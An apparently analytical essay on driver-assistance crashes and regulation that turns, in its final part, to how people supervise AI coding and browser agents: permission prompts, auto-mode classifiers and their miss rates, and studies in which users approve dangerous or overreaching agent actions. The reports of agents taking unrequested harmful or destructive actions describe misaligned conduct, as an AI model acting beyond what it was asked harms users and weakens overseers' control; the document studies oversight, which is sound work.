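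Pennsylvania presumes that a driver is impaired if a test within two hours of driving shows a blood alcohol level of 0.08 or more. It also prohibits driving with any detectable amount of cannabis in the blood, whatever its effect. The driver in the Philadelphia crash refused a police blood test, and the hospital took its sample about three and a half hours after the crash, outside the two-hour window for alcohol. Police later obtained a blood specimen with a warrant, and it showed 0.078, but the available records don't give the time of collection. The NTSB could deal with these gaps by estimating a range, but a prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

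The San Antonio driver had done something much more ordinary. Reading a map on the car's own screen is legal, and most drivers have done it for too long at some point. The officers who examined him saw no signs of intoxication, and Texas doesn't automatically require blood tests after a fatal crash. If criminal law were the only remedy, it would be hardest to hold anyone responsible for this crash, even though it had the clearest fault in the monitoring.

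### Katy: the foot on the accelerator

A crash in June 2026 shows how misleading a driver's account can be. A Tesla Model 3 travelling at more than 70 mph on a residential street in Katy, Texas, jumped a kerb and crashed through the brick wall of a house, killing Martha Avila, 76, who was standing in the front room. The driver told police that Tesla's self-driving software was on.

In July the NTSB reported that the driver had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator to the floor, according to Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). NHTSA is investigating the crash separately. Unless its findings differ, the danger came from the driver's use of the accelerator rather than a failure of supervision, so even a camera that tracked his eyes perfectly would have made no difference.

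McGee had also pressed the accelerator, and Tesla can fairly ask why he should be treated differently. The difference is that McGee, by his own account, still counted on Autopilot to stop for an obstacle while he was going 17 mph over his set speed. He misunderstood how the driving was divided between him and the system, and better warnings or a stricter design might prevent that kind of mistake. The other driver pressed the pedal to the floor on a residential street, which nobody would do because he expected the car to brake. He may have mistaken one pedal for the other, which drivers also do in cars with no automation.

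The case is also a reason to distrust early reports, whichever side they favor. The Katy driver blamed the software, the Philadelphia driver underestimated her speed by at least 8 mph, and the San Antonio driver thought he had been paying attention. In all three cases, the car's data contradicted the driver.

### Must a carmaker answer for misuse it could foresee?

Tesla and Ford both tell drivers to keep watching the road, so they can say that a driver who doesn't has misused the product. The counterargument, which NHTSA also relied on in the Autopilot recall, is that a maker has to design for foreseeable misuse as well as recommended use.

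Foreseeable misuse alone doesn't make a carmaker liable. All carmakers can foresee that some customers will speed or drive drunk, but courts don't hold them liable for every resulting crash. *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict* (Kang, 2026) reports that a trade association of manufacturers argued in the Tesla appeal that the verdict would improperly punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving.

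The argument is much stronger if the feature makes the misuse more likely and the maker had a practical way to prevent it. The San Antonio crash meets both conditions. Drivers look at navigation screens in ordinary cars too, but without BlueCruise this driver would have had to look up properly to stay in his lane. BlueCruise removed that need, and its timer required a glance of only a fifth of a second. Ford could have changed the timer in software.

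The Key Largo crash fits them too. Tesla knew which roads it had designed Autopilot for, and by 2019 General Motors was already using maps to keep Super Cruise off roads it wasn't designed for. A similar limit would probably have prevented Autopilot from running on the road where McGee dropped his phone. Without Autopilot, he might have held on to the wheel and left the phone on the floor, although some drivers reach for their phones even without driver assistance.

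The Philadelphia crash is a mixed case. A driver with that much alcohol in her blood is dangerous in any car, and BlueCruise at least kept her in her lane. It's hard to blame Ford for her drinking, or to expect a camera behind the steering wheel to see what is between her eyes and the road. It is a smaller demand that a car not drive itself at 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone, and the NTSB named Ford for this failure.

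Another objection, raised in the Tesla appeal by business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce, is that liability will scare companies away from useful technology (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers, which has money at stake as the business groups do, answered that liability gives companies an incentive to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

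Spread over the 2 million cars in the Autopilot recall, Tesla's share of the compensatory damages comes to about $21 a car, and the whole award to about $120. A company that expected to pay $21 a car might decide against fitting a better sensor, but at $120 it would have more reason to fit one. One award is a poor guide to the total a company will pay, though, because that depends on how many crashes lead to claims and on settlements that outsiders never see.

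A driver is still responsible when the maker shares the blame, and the Florida jury put most of it on McGee. But holding the maker partly responsible changes who pays when a driver can't pay for the harm he has done. In San Antonio, Philadelphia, Key Largo and Katy, everyone who died was outside the supervised car. They had no control over how closely its driver was watching the road, and its attention reminders could not have alerted them.

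## What do regulators and safety raters now require?

Bystanders can't tell whether the driver of an approaching car is watching the road, so they have to rely on regulators to make carmakers monitor drivers' attention. European authorities examine driver-assistance systems before they go on sale, while the American regulator mostly acts after crashes and complaints. Safety raters test cars on both continents, but they can't ban a badly designed system.

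| | Before sale | Evidence | If the system falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA (United States) | The carmaker certifies its own cars | Crash reports, complaints, data demanded from carmakers | Investigation, possibly a recall |
| European type approval | A national authority has to approve the system | Tests, the carmaker's data, regular reports after approval | No approval, or measures against the carmaker |
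| Euro NCAP | No legal role | Timed tests of how the car responds when a driver looks away | Fewer points |
| IIHS | No legal role | Tests of the safeguards around partial automation | A lower rating |

### No American standard for watching the driver

American carmakers certify that their cars meet federal safety standards, and the regulator checks the cars once they are in use, according to the Dutch vehicle authority RDW. This works only where a standard exists. NHTSA has written one for emergency braking, and it covers crashes like those in San Antonio and Philadelphia, in which a fast car hit a stationary one at night.

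No federal standard for driver monitoring existed in March 2026, when the NTSB described an "urgent need" for one, and NHTSA does not appear to have issued one by early December. Federal standards let a carmaker sell a hands-free system with any attention-reminder timer it chooses.

Even an act of Congress doesn't guarantee a rule. Congress gave NHTSA a deadline to require technology against impaired driving in all new passenger cars, and the agency missed it. The NTSB raised the missed deadline in its report on the Philadelphia crash because the driver had been drinking.

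NHTSA relies instead on its power to investigate defects, which lets it act against designs that rule-writers didn't foresee. In the Tesla recall, it didn't matter that the drivers had passed the company's own attention check. But an investigation usually starts only after people have crashed, and NHTSA then has to argue that the design was defective, with no agreed time limit to measure it against.

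No federal standard sets a time by which a car using driver assistance must wake a sleeping driver or stop. In October 2026, a Tesla in Fairfield, California, drove through a freeway closure marked with cones and flares and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on, though they had not confirmed this, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). If he was right, the car failed to wake him or stop in time.

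Carmakers must file crash reports, but the NTSB found that companies differ in how many incidents they report and how they learn about them, and concluded that NHTSA's data is probably incomplete. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes three crashes in the federal filings in which one of these systems was reportedly on, but the public versions are redacted, so it is unclear how much anyone outside the agency can learn from them.

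### What the NTSB asked for in 2026

On 14 April 2026, the NTSB (2026) sent its six new recommendations to the Department of Transportation, NHTSA and Ford. It asked them to reply within 90 days, by 13 July, but none of the three has to follow the recommendations.

| Recommendation | Sent to | Request |
|---|---|---|
| H-26-1 | Department of Transportation | Issue guidelines for partial automation, including maximum speeds based on what a system can handle |
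| H-26-2 | NHTSA | Require new Level 2 cars to notify their maker of reportable crashes |
| H-26-3 | NHTSA | Require new Level 2 cars to record whether the system was available and on, the alerts it gave and any faults |
| H-26-4 | NHTSA | Require driver monitoring that adds up short glances, distinguishes the road from a phone held in front of it, and times its alerts to keep drivers' eyes on the road |
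| H-26-5 | Ford | Build the same kind of monitoring into new cars |
| H-26-6 | Ford | In new cars, let BlueCruise run only with emergency braking on and with suitable limits on speeding |

Both requests to Ford cover only new vehicles. Even if Ford accepted them in full, a 2022 Mach-E could still have a timer that resets after a 0.2-second look at the road.

The request for a driver-monitoring rule sets no time limits. It calls for systems "capable of minimizing" disengagement and misuse, which is a goal rather than a test a car can pass or fail. NHTSA would have to decide how many seconds a driver may look away, how long the driver must look back at the road to reset the count, and how many false alarms are acceptable. Adding up glances is much easier than recognising a phone in the driver's line of sight.

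The NTSB has asked for some of this before. In 2017, it asked the Department of Transportation to define the data that investigators need after a crash involving automation. It also asked NHTSA to make sure new cars recorded this data, and to make carmakers report crashes and the miles driven with the system on. In 2026, it closed all three requests as "unacceptable action" and replaced them with new ones. It found the response to two 2020 requests about performance standards for driver monitoring acceptable, although neither had led to a standard.

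The new list drops the request for mileage. Without mileage figures, nobody outside the companies can turn a count of crashes, such as the 20 after the Tesla recall, into a crash rate.

### Full Self-Driving in glare and dust

NHTSA has two investigations into Full Self-Driving (FSD), both separate from its query about the Autopilot recall. The older one concerns poor camera visibility. FSD relies entirely on cameras, so Tesla added software that is supposed to detect when glare or airborne material such as dust has impaired them and warn the driver.

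On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering 3,203,754 cars. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one fatal, and six more that may be related. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before impact. FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

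An attention reminder would not solve this problem, because a driver can be looking straight ahead and still assume that the car detects what he sees. He needs to know that the car has stopped detecting it, and a warning just before impact gives him almost no time to act.

Tesla started work on an update in June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA still had no information about when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

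### Red lights and wrong lanes

The other FSD case began in October 2025 and covers about 2.9 million cars. NHTSA had 58 reports of traffic violations, including running red lights and changing into lanes of oncoming traffic. Fourteen of the reports involved crashes, which injured 23 people, according to Sina Auto's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a repost of an article by the Chinese news agency Xinhua. In six reports, a Tesla entered a junction on red and hit another vehicle.

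*Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026) reports that the count had risen to 62 by December and that NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 February to answer its questions, five weeks more than planned. Tesla later got another extension, to 13 April, for two of the requests because it had so much material to review, according to an NHTSA record (2026).

Many of the drivers said the car had given no warning before it behaved erratically. Tesla answers that it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to intervene at all times. But even a driver who is ready can have very little time. Suppose a car is approaching a red light at 40 mph. To stop gently, it has to start braking about 53 metres before the line. A driver who brakes hard needs about 23 metres. The driver can't be sure the car has missed the light until it passes the first point, and has to be braking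 by the second. The car covers the 30 metres between them in 1.7 seconds, and an alert person may need 1.5 seconds to react.

So a better driver monitoring system would do little about some of these violations, because making sure the driver is looking at the light doesn't give him more time to react.

### BlueCruise and two thousand complaints

NHTSA opened its BlueCruise investigation after the two fatal crashes of 2024. The agency has received more than 2,000 driver reports of problems with the system, and Ford has reported 32 crashes since 2021 in which its automation was suspected to be on, three of them fatal. These figures come from Hindustan Times' *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation.

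Ford told NHTSA that about three dozen of the 2,000 reports involved crashes, and that BlueCruise was in hands-free mode in nine. It also claims more than half a billion miles of driving with the system. Ford heard about both of the fatal 2024 crashes late and from other people, so there may well be others it has never heard about. Nine crashes in more than half a billion miles would be an excellent record if the count were complete.

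The case has also brought Ford's own research to light. Jacobs reports in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes* that in an early trial that used General Motors' Super Cruise for comparison, 80% of participants missed critical cues when the system disengaged, and a quarter thought the car could steer itself without lane markings. In Ford's 2019 studies, more than half of participants pressed the wrong buttons or wrongly expected the system to correct a drift out of the lane.

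Ford says it improved the displays and the wording of the alerts before it released BlueCruise in 2021, and that it has found no sign of driver confusion since. That may be true, and trials are meant to find such mistakes. But no American authority had to review the trial results or test the improved version before the cars went on sale.

### What Europe checks before sale

Most European countries apply technical rules written at the United Nations. Regulation 79 covers steering equipment, and the newer Regulation 171 covers "driver control assistance systems", which are roughly what SAE calls Level 2. A national authority tests a system against the rules and issues a type approval if it passes.

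According to the Finnish transport agency Traficom, existing rules normally require drivers to keep their hands on the wheel when a system helps with steering, but authorities can approve hands-off driving on motorways. BMW has approval for hands-off motorway driving combined with automated lane changes. Ford obtained approval for BlueCruise under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, which allows exemptions for new technology.

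Tesla also used Article 39, because FSD didn't fit Regulation 171. Tesla's web page *Article 39*, which sets out its evidence, lists five exemptions the company requested.

| Subject | What Tesla asked for |
|---|---|
| Highways | The car can begin manoeuvres itself and leave out requests to hold the wheel, if the camera can monitor the driver |
| Other roads | The same |
| Inattentive drivers | The car can begin a manoeuvre even if it has just warned the driver to pay attention |
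| Cornering | Stronger sideways forces than the rule allows |
| Speed | The car can exceed the speed limit it has detected to suit the surrounding traffic |

Tesla supported the request about inattentive drivers with data on 513 million lane changes that FSD made in North America. Only 2.5% of them began within seven seconds after an attention warning, which Tesla takes as proof that drivers were highly attentive. But that is still nearly 13 million lane changes. The figure also depends on the attention monitor it is meant to vindicate, so a driver like the one in San Antonio, whose car rated him as attentive, could count as attentive in Tesla's data too.

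Tesla's crash figures on the same page are better than the ones it usually publishes because they separate highways from city streets and compare FSD with manual driving in Teslas with active safety features on. Major collisions were 40% to 69% less frequent with FSD, depending on road type. Tesla acknowledges that it could not adjust for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that the comparison doesn't prove FSD caused the difference.

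### The Dutch approval

The RDW relied on its own tests as well as Tesla's figures. Its staff spent more than 3,000 hours on tests, with over 1,000 test runs on tracks and public roads, and used data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving in Europe, according to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. The assessment took more than 18 months. The approval, granted in April 2026 under Regulation 171 with exemptions, was at first valid only in the Netherlands, according to Electrek's *Tesla gets FSD Supervised approved in the Netherlands* (2026).

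In the Dutch version of Tesla's system, the car must watch the driver's eyes and check that his hands are free to take the wheel. This monitoring is stricter than in the American version, and Tesla must check any update with the RDW, the Dutch regulator, before releasing it, according to CNA's *Dutch regulator to seek EU approval for Tesla's self-driving software*. In the poor-visibility case, NHTSA was still trying to find out which cars had an update.

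Tesla also has to report on the system every month instead of once a year. In its explanation after a parliamentary debate on 16 June, the RDW said that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with FSD "without any relevant incidents". This is encouraging, though the RDW doesn't define a relevant incident. Even if such incidents happened once every 8 million kilometres on average, there would be a 5% chance of driving 24 million without one. Ordinary drivers would also usually cover that distance without a fatal crash, because fatal crashes are so rare.

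The RDW has become a little more careful in its claims. When it announced the approval, it said strict monitoring made the system "safer than other driver assistance systems". In its later explanation, it called the system "at least as safe".

Approval before sale didn't make every condition strict. The original version let drivers set a margin of up to 50% above the speed limit. In June, the Swedish Transport Administration asked for the feature to be removed and recommended that EU countries vote against the system if it stayed, according to GoAuto (2026). Germany then agreed a lower margin with Tesla, and in November the RDW approved a cap of 10%, with the setting returning to zero each time the car starts. On a French motorway with a limit of 130 km/h, the old margin would in theory have allowed 195 km/h and the new one allows 143, according to Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026).

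Two weeks later, the RDW approved the requirement to hold the wheel when driving above 130 km/h (San Vicente, 2026, *Fini les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD*). Both changes came within eight months of the original approval, and no European authority had to prove that the first version was defective.

### From one country to twenty-seven

Other EU countries can accept the Dutch approval without testing the system themselves, according to The Next Web's *Slovenia becomes the sixth EU country to clear Tesla’s FSD*. By early November, nine had done so. This avoids a lot of duplicated work, but it leaves drivers in ten countries dependent on one authority's judgement.

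EU-wide approval needs votes from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population. ETSC says their representatives could vote on 15 December. According to its paper *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*, if they approve the exemption, the European Commission must then propose changes to Regulation 171 itself. An exemption for Tesla could therefore become the starting point for a rule that applies to every carmaker.

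ETSC objects that the committee meets in private, so safety groups have no formal chance to ask questions. It had already complained in *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) that FSD seemed to go beyond even the next planned set of amendments to the regulation. In response to requests for more openness, the RDW says it can't always publish the commercially sensitive information that manufacturers share with it.

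Neither regulator publishes enough for outsiders to check whether Tesla's recall worked, or whether FSD is as safe as the RDW believes. NHTSA publishes its questions to carmakers but often not their answers, and the RDW publishes its conclusions but not the data behind them.

### What the safety ratings add

The NTSB cited the tests by Euro NCAP and IIHS as evidence that stricter requirements are practical. Euro NCAP already tests whether cars detect repeated short glances, and the NTSB now wants NHTSA to require cars to do so. A car with BlueCruise 1.0's timer would lose Euro NCAP points for missing these glances, but Ford could still sell it.

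Raters can change their tests much faster than governments can change the law. By 2026 Euro NCAP had dropped the fixed reset time it used in October 2025. That change gave carmakers more freedom, but Euro NCAP could close a loophole just as quickly, within a year or so.

Ratings have less influence on a company whose cars sell well without good ones. Buyers who want a car that lets them look at their phones may prefer one with a poor grade for its safeguards. Ratings also come from tests of particular cars with particular software, and a later update can make the attention reminders looser or stricter.

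### Should the law set the number of seconds?

A carmaker that shortens its reminder timer today risks losing subscribers to a more lenient rival. A legal limit that applied to every carmaker would remove that risk. It would also let a regulator reject a bad timer after an afternoon of testing, without waiting for hundreds of crashes.

But carmakers can comply with a badly written rule without changing their systems. If the law had required an alert after 5 seconds of continuously looking away, BlueCruise 1.0 would have complied, and the San Antonio driver would have received the same two reminders. A useful rule also has to count repeated glances away from the road and specify how long a driver must look back at the road before the count restarts.

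Tesla argues more broadly that FSD learns to drive from examples, which makes it incompatible with rules written for software that follows fixed instructions. This is a reasonable objection to limits on cornering forces or on when a car can change lanes. It has little bearing on attention reminders, because a tester can time how long an alert takes to sound without knowing how the car decides to steer.

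The speed of change is a better argument for flexibility. Checking every update in advance delays improvements as well as mistakes, and a fix for the poor-visibility warnings would need the same check as a feature that lets drivers text. Regulators could reduce the delay by letting carmakers release updates that only make warnings earlier, and examining before release those that make warnings later or less frequent. Some early warnings would be false alarms, but a carmaker could withdraw those once it noticed.

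A rule is still worth having despite false alarms, but it should be written carefully to limit them. A standard that penalized only missed distractions would encourage carmakers to fit a cheap camera that beeps too often. Testers could also fail cars that beep when the driver looks at a mirror.

Tesla also claims that the limits in Regulation 171 make systems less useful and less comfortable, so people don't adopt technology that would make them safer. The importance of this argument depends on how much safer the technology is. ETSC's *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* replies that independent research has found no benefit from this kind of assistance beyond the crash-avoidance features that EU law already requires. Tesla's figures suggest a large benefit, but they can't separate the effect of FSD from the conditions in which people choose to use it. Until someone separates the two, governments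 can't know how delaying a hands-free system affects the number of crashes.

If cars recorded more data, this would be easier to find out. Drivers wouldn't notice a recorder that stores the alerts they received, so false alarms and the loss of a popular feature aren't reasons to reject the NTSB's requests about data. Carmakers could fairly object on grounds of cost and customer privacy, but Ford's cars already collected much of this data.

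## Do people who supervise software agents behave like these drivers?

A company that sells a software agent can log every request for approval and every answer, so it can see habits that a carmaker has to reconstruct after a crash. Published figures show that users approve nearly every request, and users in the largest experiment approved most of the dangerous ones too. It is harder to tell whether experienced users who stop approving each step have grown complacent or found a better way to supervise.

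### Prompts, allow-lists and watch mode

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a bug. The agent reads files, edits them and runs commands on his computer. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes the original default, which let the agent read files and run a few safe commands without asking, but required his permission before it changed anything or ran most other commands. Each prompt shows him the proposed action, and the agent waits for his answer.

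Someone supervising a software agent can reduce the number of prompts with an allow-list, a set of rules for actions the agent may take without asking. A rule might allow only a single code formatter, or it might allow any Python script. A script can do almost anything on a computer, so the broader rule comes close to approving everything in advance. The supervisor can also use an option whose name begins with "dangerously" to turn the prompts off altogether.

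A sandbox confines the agent to certain folders and approved internet addresses, and lets it work there without asking. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use.

Since March 2026, users have also been able to leave the decisions to a second AI model by using auto mode, a setting introduced in Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). This model, a classifier, blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment, and the agent then tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the prompts return. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users can interrupt and redirect the agent in any setting.

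Agents that operate a web browser need different checks, because they can spend money or send messages. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes an agent that asks for confirmation before it completes a purchase or sends an email. In OpenAI's tests, the agent asked in every case involving a financial transaction and in 91% of all the cases where it should have, a figure the company considers an underestimate. A user who relies on these confirmations gets no warning when the agent fails to ask, much as a driver gets none about a hazard the car hasn't detected.

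When it launched in July 2025, the same agent had a "watch mode" for sensitive sites, such as email or banking, that paused it if the user became inactive or left the conversation. This is the closest these products come to a driver monitoring system, and it resembles Tesla's torque sensor more than a gaze camera. A user who keeps the conversation open and occasionally touches the mouse could presumably pass the check while reading something else.

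### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the August announcement. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading the prompts. If 97 of every 100 prompts are for useful, harmless commands, a user who reads each one carefully should approve 97 of them. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they do examine some things. But a plan gives a programmer much more to disagree with than a single command does.

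People's settings are better evidence that they find the prompts a burden. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands, and many of those rules were broad enough to permit nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

Prompts can also fail to inform people who do read them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

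Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study to find out what people miss. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop may reflect fading vigilance or differences between the testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers. Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because more than four in five testers approved the command even early on.

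The testers were working in a test environment on code that wasn't their own, so they had less to lose than most users. A programmer whose files were at risk would probably be more careful. Anthropic also published the result to justify a change to its own product. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that it would remain even if the exact figures were off by a good deal, but an independent repetition would be valuable.

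People did much better in an experiment where unwanted actions were common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of everyday tasks. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved each action separately stopped about 60% of those seven, by a rough calculation from Yan's figures.

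They did much better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because they had only 18 prompts to read, the prompts described everyday actions, and everyone had practised on examples first. The difference also fits the laboratory finding that people often miss road hazards when hazards are rare, since a bad command may turn up only once in several hundred prompts.

### What users report about themselves

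People appear more careful in surveys than in the experiment with paid testers. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed, and a fifth said they approved by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that the prompts defeated the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

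About three-quarters of the respondents said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than other requests. That would make low overall attention less worrying, as long as users can recognise a dangerous request before reading it properly.

But people don't reliably notice their own lapses. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) includes a preliminary study of 12 people, who could describe having supervised an AI system less closely but might not notice it at the time, much like the Ford driver in San Antonio.

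In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about seven types of agent action, including running destructive commands and reading secret files. Of the developers, 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code the agent wrote and 67% among the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The careful reviewers were checking the finished code, and a command that deletes data or exposes a password may leave no trace in it.

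Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users probably hear about more incidents and also approve more.

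Both surveys relied on volunteers' self-reports. Wu and colleagues also discarded almost two-thirds of their 583 submissions, including duplicates, suspiciously fast answers and a few from self-declared bots, so their percentages are only a rough guide to developers in general.

### What it costs to catch one bad action

Users who don't read every prompt may be making a reasonable choice about their time. Suppose one prompt in 500 is for a harmful action and each prompt takes 10 seconds to read. A user who reads them all spends about 83 minutes for each harmful action he catches. That is worth the time if the action would have deleted a company's customer records, but not if it would have overwritten a scratch file that he could restore in a minute.

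If a filter removes 80% of the harmless prompts and keeps the harmful one, he reads about 101 prompts instead of 500, and the time he spends per harmful action he catches falls to about 17 minutes. If the filter wrongly lets 17% of the harmful actions through without asking him, that time rises only to about 20 minutes, but he never gets a chance to stop those actions.

| | Prompts to read | Reading time | Harmful actions caught | Time per catch |
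|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 500 | 83 minutes | 1 | 83 minutes |
| Filter removes 80% of harmless prompts | 101 | 17 minutes | 1 | 17 minutes |
| The same filter also loses 17% of harmful ones | 101 | 17 minutes | 0.83 | 20 minutes |

The prompt counts are invented, but Anthropic reported that an early version of auto mode's classifier missed 17% of real dangerous actions. It tested the classifier on only 52 such actions, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 10% to 30%. Anthropic also warned that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action by hand.

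The table also assumes that the user recognises every harmful prompt he reads. If he spent 10 seconds on each of the 500 and caught only 13.6% of the harmful ones, as the paid testers did, he would need about ten hours of reading for each one he caught. Few people would keep that up, and a company would be wrong to rely on them to do so.

A filter might also make people more attentive, since about one in 100 of the remaining prompts is harmful instead of one in 500. But the results for standing rules in Yan's experiment are a reason not to count on this. One group chose in advance whether the agent could always do certain kinds of things, such as spending money or deleting something, could never do them, or had to ask each time. This cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the group blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people who decided on each action separately.

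People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the rules were not especially permissive. But this only postponed the decisions, and people mostly said yes when asked. They had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through. The designs differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show why this group approved so much, but it does show that fewer prompts don't necessarily lead to better decisions.

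### Complacency, or stepping in when needed?

The best data on how supervision changes with experience come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed millions of interactions. Before auto mode was released, users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions ran about 20% of sessions with every action approved automatically, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. The increase could reflect the same complacency that drivers develop when a system rarely fails.

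But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around 10 sessions interrupted in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%, where a turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic thinks beginners rarely need to interrupt because they approve each step before it happens, whereas experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If experienced users were simply complacent, we would expect them to interrupt less, so the rise is evidence for Anthropic's view.

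Interruptions are weaker evidence that users are watching for danger. The most common reason was to give the agent missing technical information or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Catching a harmful action wasn't among the main reasons listed. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they intervened when the agent had misunderstood the task, but only 34% when it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A user can closely follow whether the agent is fixing the bug while hardly noticing what it deletes.

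Some of the rise in interruptions may also come from how they are counted. A user who approves every step can correct the agent by refusing a prompt, but one who approves automatically has to interrupt. Interruptions could therefore rise while total corrections fell. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more human help, as Anthropic acknowledges.

The experienced users may also have been unusual from the start. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had to average about five a day. People that enthusiastic might have switched off the prompts early regardless of what experience had taught them.

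Wu and colleagues looked for signs that developers who gave agents more freedom made up for it in other ways, and found none. These developers were more likely to approve actions without close review and used no more safeguards than the others, which counts against the idea that they were deliberately trading one kind of check for another. However, 57% of all the developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary, and the survey couldn't measure how well they did this.

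Watching an agent work is difficult even for people who try. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents on web pages containing dark patterns, which are designs meant to manipulate visitors. They focused on the agent's chosen path and paid less attention to the rest of the page. Eight participants said they looked back and forth between the agent's written plan and its actions, and often missed actions as a result. Still, in 14 of 16 tasks people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising, largely because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. So stepping in can work, at least for people who know they are in a study.

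An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would plant a harmless imitation of a dangerous action in sessions with automatic approval, as Anthropic did with its prompts, and record whether and how quickly the user interrupted. Experienced users should catch at least as many of these as beginners who approve each step if they have changed how they supervise, but fewer if they are complacent, however often they interrupt for other reasons.

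Companies could also learn a lot from their existing logs by following the same people from their first month onwards and counting refusals and interruptions together, per hour of the agent's work. They would also need to check when the interruptions came, since stopping an agent ten seconds after it deletes a file helps only if there is a backup. Only 0.8% of actions on Anthropic's public API appeared to be irreversible, so a late interruption would often be good enough, but it would fail for those irreversible actions, where supervision matters most.

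### Who did the measuring

Most of these figures come from Anthropic, which benefits when people use its agents for longer. It has published unflattering numbers, including its classifier's misses, and outsiders ran some of its safety tests. But nobody else can check how it counted approvals in its own logs, and its comparison of real sessions has a common weakness.

Among sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic takes this as a sign that auto mode prevents harm, which may well be true. But users might keep manual approval for their riskiest work, as Anthropic recommends, which would make manual sessions look worse even if the approval prompts helped. Tesla's comparison of crashes with and without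 Autopilot has the same kind of problem.

### What the product pages promise and ask

Anthropic markets auto mode mainly as freedom from supervision. The launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, says that by default "you can't kick off a large task and walk away", and presents auto mode as a solution. The August post calls it practical to leave newer models "running for hours on large tasks". In a customer story, *Running auto mode in production*, a programmer named Kai describes running three or four sessions at once and says he will "just check in when I need to".

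At the end of the August post, Anthropic says that auto mode does not eliminate risk and still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems a business runs on). Kai seems to follow similar advice, since he returns to interactive mode for work that affects other teams.

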